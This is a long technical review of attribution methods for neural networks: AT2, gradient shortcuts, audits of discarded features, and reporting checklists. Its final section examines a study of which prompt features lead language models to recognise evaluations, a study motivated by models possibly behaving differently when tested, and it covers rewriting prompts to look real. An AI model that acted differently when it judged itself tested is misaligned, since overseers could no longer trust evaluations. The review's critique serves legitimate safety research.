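Averaging attention over every head gives the same weight to heads that copy facts and heads that do something unrelated. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much to rely on each head from removal tests. Their method, AT2, gives source $i$ (a token, sentence or passage) the score

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

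where $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source while the model writes its output. It is summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the output's. Each head has one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell h}$, which stays the same for every prompt.

Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives passage P attention of 0.5 and passage Q 0.1, and the second gives P 0.1 and Q 0.7. Averaging the two heads ranks Q first, by 0.4 to 0.3. If removal tests on other prompts have shown that only the first head predicts what matters, giving the heads coefficients of 1 and 0 ranks P first, by 0.5 to 0.1.

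To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 training examples and randomly remove tokens from each one 32 times, dropping each token with probability ½. They measure the probability of the original output after each removal, then adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with those probabilities (on a logit scale). Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. To attribute a new output, AT2 only combines the model's attention weights for that output using the learned coefficients.

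AT2 was evaluated on four summarisation and question-answering datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. The first measure was comprehensiveness, the drop in the output's log-probability when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. The second was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources.

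AT2 consistently beat plain averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as surrogate models, which, like LIME, need new random removals for each output. Plain averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, although it had done well on the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models tested by Jantsch and colleagues. AT2 worked about as well with coefficients learned from a general set of instructions as with those learned from the task itself.

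For each output, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. A surrogate of similar quality needed at least 32 passes per output. But AT2 also needed 64,000 passes for training, so compared with a surrogate that uses 32 passes, it saves computation overall only after about 2,000 outputs. AT2 therefore suits a system in regular use better than a one-off investigation.

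Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to prune HotpotQA prompts. They scored each passage, kept only the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with averaged attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 removals.

AT2 is useful for pruning because removing the passages it scored low improved the answers. The answers could improve only if some of them changed, so the discarded passages, taken together, must have affected the output in this experiment despite their low scores.

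The removals used in training calibrate AT2 as a screen by showing how well each head predicts the effects of removal, on average over the training prompts. AT2 removes nothing from a new prompt, so a high score there is still a prediction. It can fail when sources interact, because the score adds up separate contributions. Attention also reflects all the words the model might write next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it may attend to evidence for both, whichever word it then writes. Removing the top-ranked source and rerunning the model would validate that one finding with a single pass.

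Predictors for closed models, which provide neither attention nor gradients, have a similar limit. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a network on a model's prompts and responses to predict which prompt sentences influenced a chosen output sentence. Once trained, the network makes no further queries to the model, so its predictions for new outputs also go untested.

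### Estimating every removal with a bound on the error

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each source without running the model separately for each one. It gives every source a weight between 0 (fully visible) and 1 (hidden from attention) and expands the output in powers of these weights. One gradient calculation provides the first-order term for every source.

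Higher-order terms raise the problem that batched curvature scores had with internal components, where a source's own curvature gets mixed with its interactions with all the others. Random directions separate them. If $T$ is the matrix of second-order coefficients and each $g_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, then

$$g_i \sum_j T_{ij}\, g_j = T_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} g_i g_j\, T_{ij}$$

The products $g_i g_j$ are positive as often as negative, so averaging over many random draws leaves only $T_{ii}$, the source's own curvature. For $F = ab$, where the batched score wrongly flagged both factors, each draw gives $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and these average to the correct value, 0. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which extends the method to higher orders.

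They reserve exact removals for the sources whose estimates vary most between draws, which need not be the sources with the largest estimated effects that a top-$k$ screen would choose. Keeping the error in every estimate to about $\varepsilon$ takes a number of model evaluations proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of the prompt's length. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

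The guarantee requires the model to be stable, meaning that the terms of the expansion shrink fast enough as their order rises. So far, there is limited evidence that language models meet this condition. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B and 12 passages, the gradient correctly ranked the passage containing the answer first. Liaw and colleagues computed the effect of removing that passage exactly and estimated the effects of the other 11 from eight random directions. The terms did shrink over the four orders measured, but the passage containing the answer was always visible during this measurement. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing all 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

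### Gradients in place of exhaustive tests

Exact Shapley values for 20 features require about a million model runs, one for each subset of features. *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022) considers only a few cooperating features for each feature. It chooses them using cross-gradients, which measure how much changing one feature alters the slope of the model's output with respect to another. In the phrase "not bad", the method should pair the two words if the slope for "bad" depends strongly on "not".

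With a budget of $N$ runs per feature, the method keeps $\log_2(N/2)$ cooperators. A budget of 64 runs allows five, because five cooperators form 32 subsets and each subset needs one run with the feature and one without it. Scoring 20 features then takes 1,280 runs, plus the cross-gradients. Every feature still gets a score, but the screen can miss interactions between features. The method selects cooperators to minimise an upper bound on the resulting error.

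Genomics provides a more complete reference than language does. Researchers usually explain networks that predict gene activity from DNA with in silico saturation mutagenesis, which changes each base to each of the three alternatives and reruns the network. The 3,000 mutants of a 1,000-base sequence cover every single substitution, and none leaves a gap as deleting a word does.

If the input has a 1 for the base present at a position and a 0 for the other three, the estimated effect of replacing base $a$ with base $b$ at position $\ell$ is the difference between two gradients:

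$$\Delta F \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{\ell,b}} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{\ell,a}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give all 3,000 estimates. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) found that the estimates resembled the exhaustive results about as closely as different models' exhaustive results resembled one another. The speed-up was proportional to sequence length.

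That comparison is useful to a biologist, who already has to allow for differences between trained models. It is less useful for judging whether the gradient finds the most important mutations in a particular network, because the standard would be easy to meet if the two models disagreed a lot.

Gradient estimates also work less well in some genomic models. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, studied networks that distinguish protein-coding from noncoding RNA. They found mutation effects hard to approximate efficiently and developed a version of IG for mutations. Its scores correlated strongly with the measured effects of synonymous mutations, which leave the encoded protein unchanged. Before relying on gradients for a new network, a laboratory can check them against the exhaustive test on a few sequences.

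### Discarding pixels in stages

A screen can also operate inside a single attribution method. In *Distilled Gradient Aggregation* (2022), Jeon, Jeong and Choi compute a gradient-based map of an image, hide some pixels, compute a new map, and repeat this over 30 steps. They hide a growing share of the lowest-scoring pixels. In the early steps they also suppress the top 10%, because a few pixels with extreme scores can otherwise dominate every later map. In one photograph of a French horn, a person's face kept a high score until they added this rule.

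The final attribution is the sum of the positive scores from all steps, so a pixel hidden at one step keeps its earlier scores. Each new mask applies to the original image, so the pixel can also return at a later step, unlike a feature dropped by a top-$k$ screen.

Jeon and colleagues report that their method did better than IG in pixel-removal tests on all three image networks they tried. On Inception-v3, removing the highest-ranked pixels first gave a score of 0.041 for their method, 0.066 for IG and 0.105 for gradient × input, where lower is better. Removing the lowest-ranked first gave 0.691, 0.243 and 0.171, respectively, where higher is better. The method needs about as many gradient passes as IG with 30 steps, so it ranks pixels better but doesn't save computation. The experiments compare final rankings and have no exhaustive reference, so they can't show how many important pixels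 the method hides too early.

### When the reference also misses a source

Recall against a removal test counts only the sources whose removal changes the model's output. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage may change nothing, and the passage will then score close to zero.

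One study tested four methods, including AttriBoT and TracLLM, on models before and after training on relevant documents. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43. This measure gives the most weight to the top positions, and a score of 1 means the rankings are identical. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.33.

Trinh and colleagues interpret low overlap as a sign of unfaithful attribution, reasoning that whether a passage supports the answer doesn't depend on whether the model already knows the fact. Requiring high overlap is reasonable for a citation tool, but too strict for an account of what the model relied on, because a model that has memorised a fact may depend less on the passage.

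Their results show that a low removal score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model could answer without it. Running the model with no documents helps to tell these apart. If it still gives the same answer, a low removal score is weak evidence that a passage is irrelevant.

### Auditing what the screen discarded

AttriBoT reports the share of important sentences that its screen retained, and Allchin reports misses record by record. The other studies compare rankings, estimated effects or answer quality, which don't give a count of missed features. AttriBoT's approach requires a full removal test of every prompt, but an auditor can estimate the share retained from a random sample of the discarded features.

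Suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompts of 41 sentences each. The screen keeps 10 sentences per prompt and discards the other 31, or 31,000 in total. Removal tests confirm that 1,700 of the kept sentences matter. The auditor then picks one discarded sentence at random from each prompt, removes it from the full prompt and reruns the model. This takes 1,000 runs instead of the 31,000 it would take to test them all.

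If 10 of the 1,000 sampled sentences turn out to matter, the estimated miss rate is 1%, or about 310 sentences in total. The screen's estimated recall is

$$\frac{1{,}700}{1{,}700 + 310} \approx 85\%$$

The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts recall between 75% and 92%. The 1,000 runs are therefore enough to show that the screen misses a substantial share of the important inputs.

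If the sample contains no misses, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$. The sample needed to show that a screen missed at most $M$ of $D$ discarded features is therefore

$$n \approx \frac{3D}{M}$$

To show that recall is at least 95% in this example, the auditor has to rule out more than about 90 misses, which takes a sample of roughly 1,030 with no misses. For a single prompt with 31 discarded sentences, sampling saves little, so the auditor should test them all.

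The auditor has to decide in advance what threshold a sentence must meet to count as important, such as a fall of at least 1 in the log-probability of the answer. Liu and colleagues' outlier rule won't work here because it needs the scores of every sentence in the prompt. The auditor must also apply the same threshold to the kept sentences and test both groups in the full prompt.

Judging by AttriBoT's figures, an auditor who samples only the sentences just below the cutoff would probably miss many important ones. If keeping half the sentences also gives 90% recall with the 8-billion-parameter screen, two-thirds of the important sentences missed at a cutoff of ten were in the bottom half of the ranking. The auditor can instead sample 500 sentences from ranks 11 to 20 and 500 from ranks 21 to 41. Each miss then represents 20 discarded sentences in the first group and 42 in the second.

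This audit estimates how many features the screen missed, while the random-subset test for internal components bounds the size of the largest missed effect. The audit removes one sentence at a time, so the auditor should also look for near-duplicates among the discarded sentences and remove each set together.

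## How the practice is used and what studies should report

Guides to attribution rarely tell users to test what a screen discarded. A Bau Lab course exercise on puns comes close. Students score each word in ten puns for its effect on a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to detect whether the model has recognised the pun. They use IG, gradient × input and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the top layer. They then remove the three highest-scoring words and check that the probe's output falls. Finally, they remove low-scoring words, which should change the output little. If it falls there too, the scores have missed something. The exercise doesn't specify how many low-scoring words to remove.

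For research projects, Bau Lab recommends using two or three independent attribution methods and reporting both agreements and disagreements. Researchers should write down their predictions before running anything, ask collaborators to judge the maps blind, and try several IG baselines. If the results flip when the baseline changes, the interpretation is fragile. The top features should also beat both a random selection and a simple rule based on word frequency. The frequency rule is useful because a method that merely picked out rare words could beat random selection without revealing much about the model. Comparing the attributions with human intuition, which is also on the list, is a weaker check because it measures plausibility.

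Software documentation is less helpful for this choice. Captum's comparison table shows how much memory each method uses, how many model passes it takes and whether it needs a baseline, but has no column for faithfulness.

### What applied studies do

Applied studies often skip the validation stage or do it by eye. It has been skipped in medical coding, where hospitals assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to each patient's records. Researchers have built models that suggest these codes and highlight the supporting text. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, found that most earlier studies had used attention weights as the explanation without comparing them with other methods, and that none had measured faithfulness.

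Edin and colleagues then made the comparison by training one type of coding model with ten random seeds and testing it on 61 hospital discharge summaries in which annotators had marked the evidence for each code. The table shows the overlap between the highlighted and marked text, with the standard deviation across seeds, and how often each method highlighted nothing.

| Method | Overlap with marked evidence (F1, %) | Empty explanations (%) |
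|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1 |
| Gradient × input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5 |
| IG | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Attention multiplied by gradient × input | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0 |

Attention overlapped better with the annotators' markings than IG did, but about one in five of its explanations was empty because no token scored above the cutoff. A validator would have had nothing to check in those cases. The overlap is an imperfect measure of plausibility because annotators sometimes marked only the first mention of a condition.

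The combined score in the last row is high only for tokens that both methods rank highly, so it requires agreement in a single step. It did better than attention in removal tests. Compared with the gradient-based scores, it was better on comprehensiveness but slightly worse on sufficiency. Multiplying the two scores can still hide features that one method misses, since a token with almost no attention gets a low combined score however large its gradient is.

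Attention's results varied a lot between seeds, and Edin and colleagues traced much of this to punctuation and formatting tokens. These made up 32% of all tokens but only 6% of the marked evidence, and attention often ranked them near the top. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's overlap from 36.5% to 40.2%. The model may store information about nearby words at those positions, and the positions it uses may differ between training runs. If so, a comma near the top of an attention screen might indicate important text nearby.

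*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared IG, attention rollout and KernelSHAP on a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences about films, but did not include a removal test. Kancharla concluded that IG was the most reliable and that attention is suitable for exploration but not as the only evidence of a model's reasoning, which is close to the standard two-stage advice.

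The evidence for that ranking is mostly visual. IG highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout tended to highlight punctuation and a special token at the start of the input. Kancharla defined faithfulness as the extent to which the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, so the comparison again favours methods that highlight what people expect. Kancharla gave no numbers to support the claims about stability. Removing each method's top words from the same sentences would have tested the ranking directly.

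### A proposed ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for any study that reports attributions of this kind. They note that it is not a ratified standard. The last column of the table gives their example, an IG study of an image classifier.

| Item | What to report | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, its training data and the number being explained | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
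| 2. Features and display | The unit that gets a score, and any grouping, smoothing or removal of signs | Pixels |
| 3. Baseline | The reference input or inputs | A heavily blurred copy of the image |
| 4. Meaning of absence | What replaces an absent feature, or how the inputs are perturbed | The value from the blurred copy |
| 5. Path or sampling | The path and number of steps, or the sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 steps |
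| 6. Axioms | The properties the method does and does not satisfy | Completeness, linearity and four others |
| 7. Approximation | Numerical error, samples and random seeds | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8. Sanity check | At least one test with random weights or shuffled labels | Passes as layers are randomised in turn |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each | Insertion area 0.74; maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
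| 10. Known failures | The problems likely in this setting | Flat regions; unnatural inputs along the path |

Maximum sensitivity in item 9 is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by a small amount.

The illustration shows how brief such a report can be, but it leaves gaps. Item 2 doesn't specify whether the scores keep their signs. That choice can decide the result of item 8, as it did for IG in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, so readers need to know it to interpret "passes". The insertion area of 0.74 is also hard to judge without the area for a random ranking of the same pixels.

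Sarpong and Commey's other illustration, a credit-risk model explained with SHAP, includes a measure of faithfulness but not stability, so it doesn't fully meet item 9.

Their guide to which items matter most for each family of methods creates a larger problem for two-stage studies. It lists item 9 for gradient methods but not for path methods, including IG. Researchers who followed this guide would test the faithfulness of a saliency screen but assume that the IG validator is faithful. The removal tests on language models give no reason to exempt IG, which sometimes did no better than gradient × input. Applying all ten items to both stages is safer.

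### When a disagreement counts

Sarpong and Commey also propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature.
2. Compare their baselines and what each one means by an absent feature.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more steps or samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

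Suppose saliency ranks "film" second among 500 tokens and IG ranks it 300th. The ranks might differ because saliency was computed for the raw score and IG for the probability, or because only one analysis combined the pieces of each word. Both problems are easy to fix. The researcher could then rerun IG with 500 steps instead of 50 to check whether numerical error caused its low rank for "film".

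The comparison of baselines is harder to pass because plain gradients have no baseline, so under these rules a disagreement between saliency and IG can never count as substantive. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about saliency and KernelSHAP, which measure such different things that agreement would be strange.

This is a sensible way to treat disagreement, but the protocol sets no comparable conditions for agreement. A researcher could dismiss every conflict between saliency and IG as a difference in definitions, yet still count every match as confirmation. If the two methods measure different things, a match also needs interpretation, because it may mean that the feature matters in both senses or only that the model is nearly linear in that feature.

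### Saliency cards and medical checklists

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, propose a standard description for each attribution method, based on 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations. A card covers ten attributes in three groups:

- **Methodology:** whether repeated runs give the same result, how much the settings matter, how much access to the model the method needs, how much computation it takes, and how easy its output is to understand.
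- **Sensitivity:** how the map responds to changes in the input, the label and the model.
- **Perceptibility:** how concise the map is, and how well its appearance corresponds to what the scores mean.

The nine users interviewed, including radiologists and computational biologists, had previously chosen methods because the methods were popular or familiar. With the cards, they chose according to their task. One radiologist prioritized methods with few settings, worried that a software vendor might leave a harmful default in place. A black baseline, for example, could be harmful for X-rays because black pixels can indicate a fracture.

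Cards could help researchers choose a pair of methods. A computational biologist who can use a model only through a website has no access to its gradients, which rules out saliency and IG but still allows removal tests. A team that needs hundreds of thousands of maps may need a fast screen. Comparing two cards could also reveal that the validator shares the screen's weaknesses. But cards describe only the methods, so two studies could use the same pair of cards and still differ in everything they did between the stages, including how many features they discarded.

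*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is a 44-item checklist for whole studies, which 72 panel members helped to revise over two survey rounds. The EQUATOR Network's register of health research guidelines also lists the 2024 update. Under Item 31, researchers who use explanation methods should describe the methods, their parameters, and how they validated the methods "in the current study".

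That last phrase is valuable because it rules out relying on a method's reputation or on tests of other models. But item 31 doesn't define validation, so authors could satisfy it with a removal test, a second attribution map or a radiologist's approval of the heat map. The wording is also odd, because Tejani and colleagues discourage the term "validation" as ambiguous elsewhere in the checklist.

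Authors answer each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and Tejani and colleagues encourage them to explain the last two. In practice, many papers leave item 31 out. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier assessments of 421 studies against the 2020 version. The typical study met 68% of the items that applied to it, but fewer than half of the studies reported their explanation methods and how they had validated them. Some of these studies appeared before the checklist existed, so these figures don't measure how well authors follow it today.

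Koçak and colleagues also cite research showing that journals in radiology, nuclear medicine and medical imaging rarely require any AI-specific guideline, although they recommend CLAIM more often than any other. CLAIM is therefore voluntary for most authors, as are saliency cards and the ten-item checklist. The review did not assess other guidelines for clinical AI, such as CONSORT-AI for trials and TRIPOD+AI for prediction models.

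### What a two-stage study should add

These guidelines cover the methods and evidence, but not the selection step between stages. The five additions below are inferences from research on screening and agreement and are not part of any published standard.

1. **The screening rule and the cutoff, fixed before validation.** The rule includes how a token's gradient vector becomes one score. Researchers who try several cutoffs should report them all and validate on new examples, to avoid selection bias.
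2. **The number of candidates at each stage.** A report that 18 of 20 features passed validation means one thing if the screen started with 25 features and another if it started with 5,000.
3. **A test of some discarded features.** Without one, a study can report how many of its findings held up but not how many it missed.
4. **Agreement alongside its chance level.** A reader can't judge an overlap of 80% without it.
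5. **Rejections as well as confirmations.** The study should report how many screened features failed validation and what happened to them. It should also state in advance which result takes precedence in a conflict, so that the authors can't choose the method they prefer case by case.

CLAIM already recommends that authors state their hypothesis in advance, to limit the search for chance findings, and report how many patients or images they excluded, ideally in a flowchart. A two-stage attribution study could use the same kind of flowchart to report how many features it excluded.

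For example, an auditor might screen 800 new film reviews of 500 tokens each and keep the 20 tokens with the largest gradients in every review. The report could then consist of these figures:

- The screen kept 16,000 tokens and discarded 384,000.
- Removing the kept tokens one at a time confirmed 4,400 and rejected 11,600.
- On average, 6 of the 20 kept tokens were also in IG's top 20, compared with 0.8 expected by chance.
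- Removing one random discarded token from each review found 4 that mattered, or 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 1.3%.

The screen missed an estimated 1,920 tokens, compared with 4,400 confirmed findings, which puts recall at about 70%. But the interval for recall runs from 47% to 89%, so the screen might have missed more than half of the tokens that matter. Readers couldn't tell this from the number of confirmed findings alone.

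### A published case: prompt features that signal an evaluation

Safety researchers want to know whether language models can distinguish tests from real use, because they might then behave differently during tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used IG to find which parts of a prompt lead a model to classify it as an evaluation.

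The study has two stages, although its screen doesn't use gradients. Six models with up to about 14 billion parameters first wrote explanations of why a prompt looked like a test or a real request, and another model sorted their reasons. Formatting and artificial-looking details accounted for at least 90% of the reasons for the three smallest models, but 60% for Phi-3 Medium, the largest. Most of Phi-3 Medium's other reasons involved remembered benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

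Singh and Chaudhary then ran IG on two of the models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, using 300 generated prompts. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the attribution signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. In their view, this validates the written reasons and shows that the smaller model reacts to a few surface features while the larger one uses more of the context.

| Subject | What the study states | What a reader still needs |
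|---|---|---|
| Output | The raw score for "Evaluation" minus the score for "Deployment", when the model must choose one | The size of this difference for the prompts and for the baseline |
| Features | Tokens in the prompt itself, with scores for the surrounding instructions set to zero | The share of the total that went to the instructions |
| IG settings | Zero embeddings as the baseline, 50 steps | The gap in the sum, and results with more steps and another baseline |
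| Selection | Tokens that appeared fewer than three times were dropped | The number dropped, and whether the rule was fixed in advance |
| Agreement | IG is consistent with the written reasons | A second attribution method, with the agreement expected by chance |
| Faithfulness | Rewriting prompts often changed the classification | Removal of the top tokens compared with random ones |
| Missed features | No test | Removal of some low-ranked and dropped tokens |

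The study reports its IG settings clearly, which many applied papers do not. Most of what it omits concerns the sum of the scores and what the selection left out.

The 70% and 45% figures are hard to interpret because IG scores can be negative and the study doesn't specify which total it used. For example, if four tokens score 5, 3, 2 and −4, the top token has 50% of the sum of positive scores, 36% of the sum of absolute values and 83% of the net sum. The instructions around each prompt also affect the model's answer, and they contain the words "evaluation" and "deployment". If these instructions accounted for most of the difference from the baseline, the top tokens would account for 70% of only a small remainder.

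Dropping rare tokens reduces noise, but it could also remove real cues. One of the two prompt types in the IG stage was built around artificial details, such as the made-up city "Exampleville". A name in only one prompt may contain tokens that fall below the minimum of three, even if the name determined the model's answer to that prompt.

The other prompts were built around formatting, such as multiple-choice options. The 300 prompts therefore focused on the two explanations that had dominated the first stage. No group of prompts was built around remembered benchmarks or the purpose of the request, so if the written reasons had understated those cues, the IG stage was unlikely to reveal it.

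Singh and Chaudhary went beyond comparing explanations by using the phrases IG ranked highest to guide automatic rewriting of 200 prompts that the models strongly associated with evaluation. Rewriting alone changed the classification of 59.5% of prompts for Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% for Phi-3 Medium. This is evidence that the wording matters, and the difference between the models is in the expected direction.

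The change in class after rewriting is weaker evidence that IG found the right tokens. The rewriting changed whole prompts and followed general instructions to make them sound realistic, which might have been enough to change their class without IG. Some prompts chosen for their extreme scores might also have changed class after any rewriting. A control using the same instructions with randomly chosen phrases would separate these effects.

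Most of the missing checks take little computation compared with the original analysis. Running IG with 50 steps on 300 prompts takes 15,000 forward and 15,000 backward passes for each model. Measuring the output for every prompt and its baseline takes 600 forward passes. Removing the top 5% of tokens from each prompt, and separately removing each of 50 random sets of the same size, takes another 15,300. Testing one randomly chosen discarded token per prompt takes 300 more, and if none of those tokens mattered, the miss rate would probably be below about 1%. Together, the three checks take 16,200 forward passes and no backward passes, which is less computation than the IG analysis.
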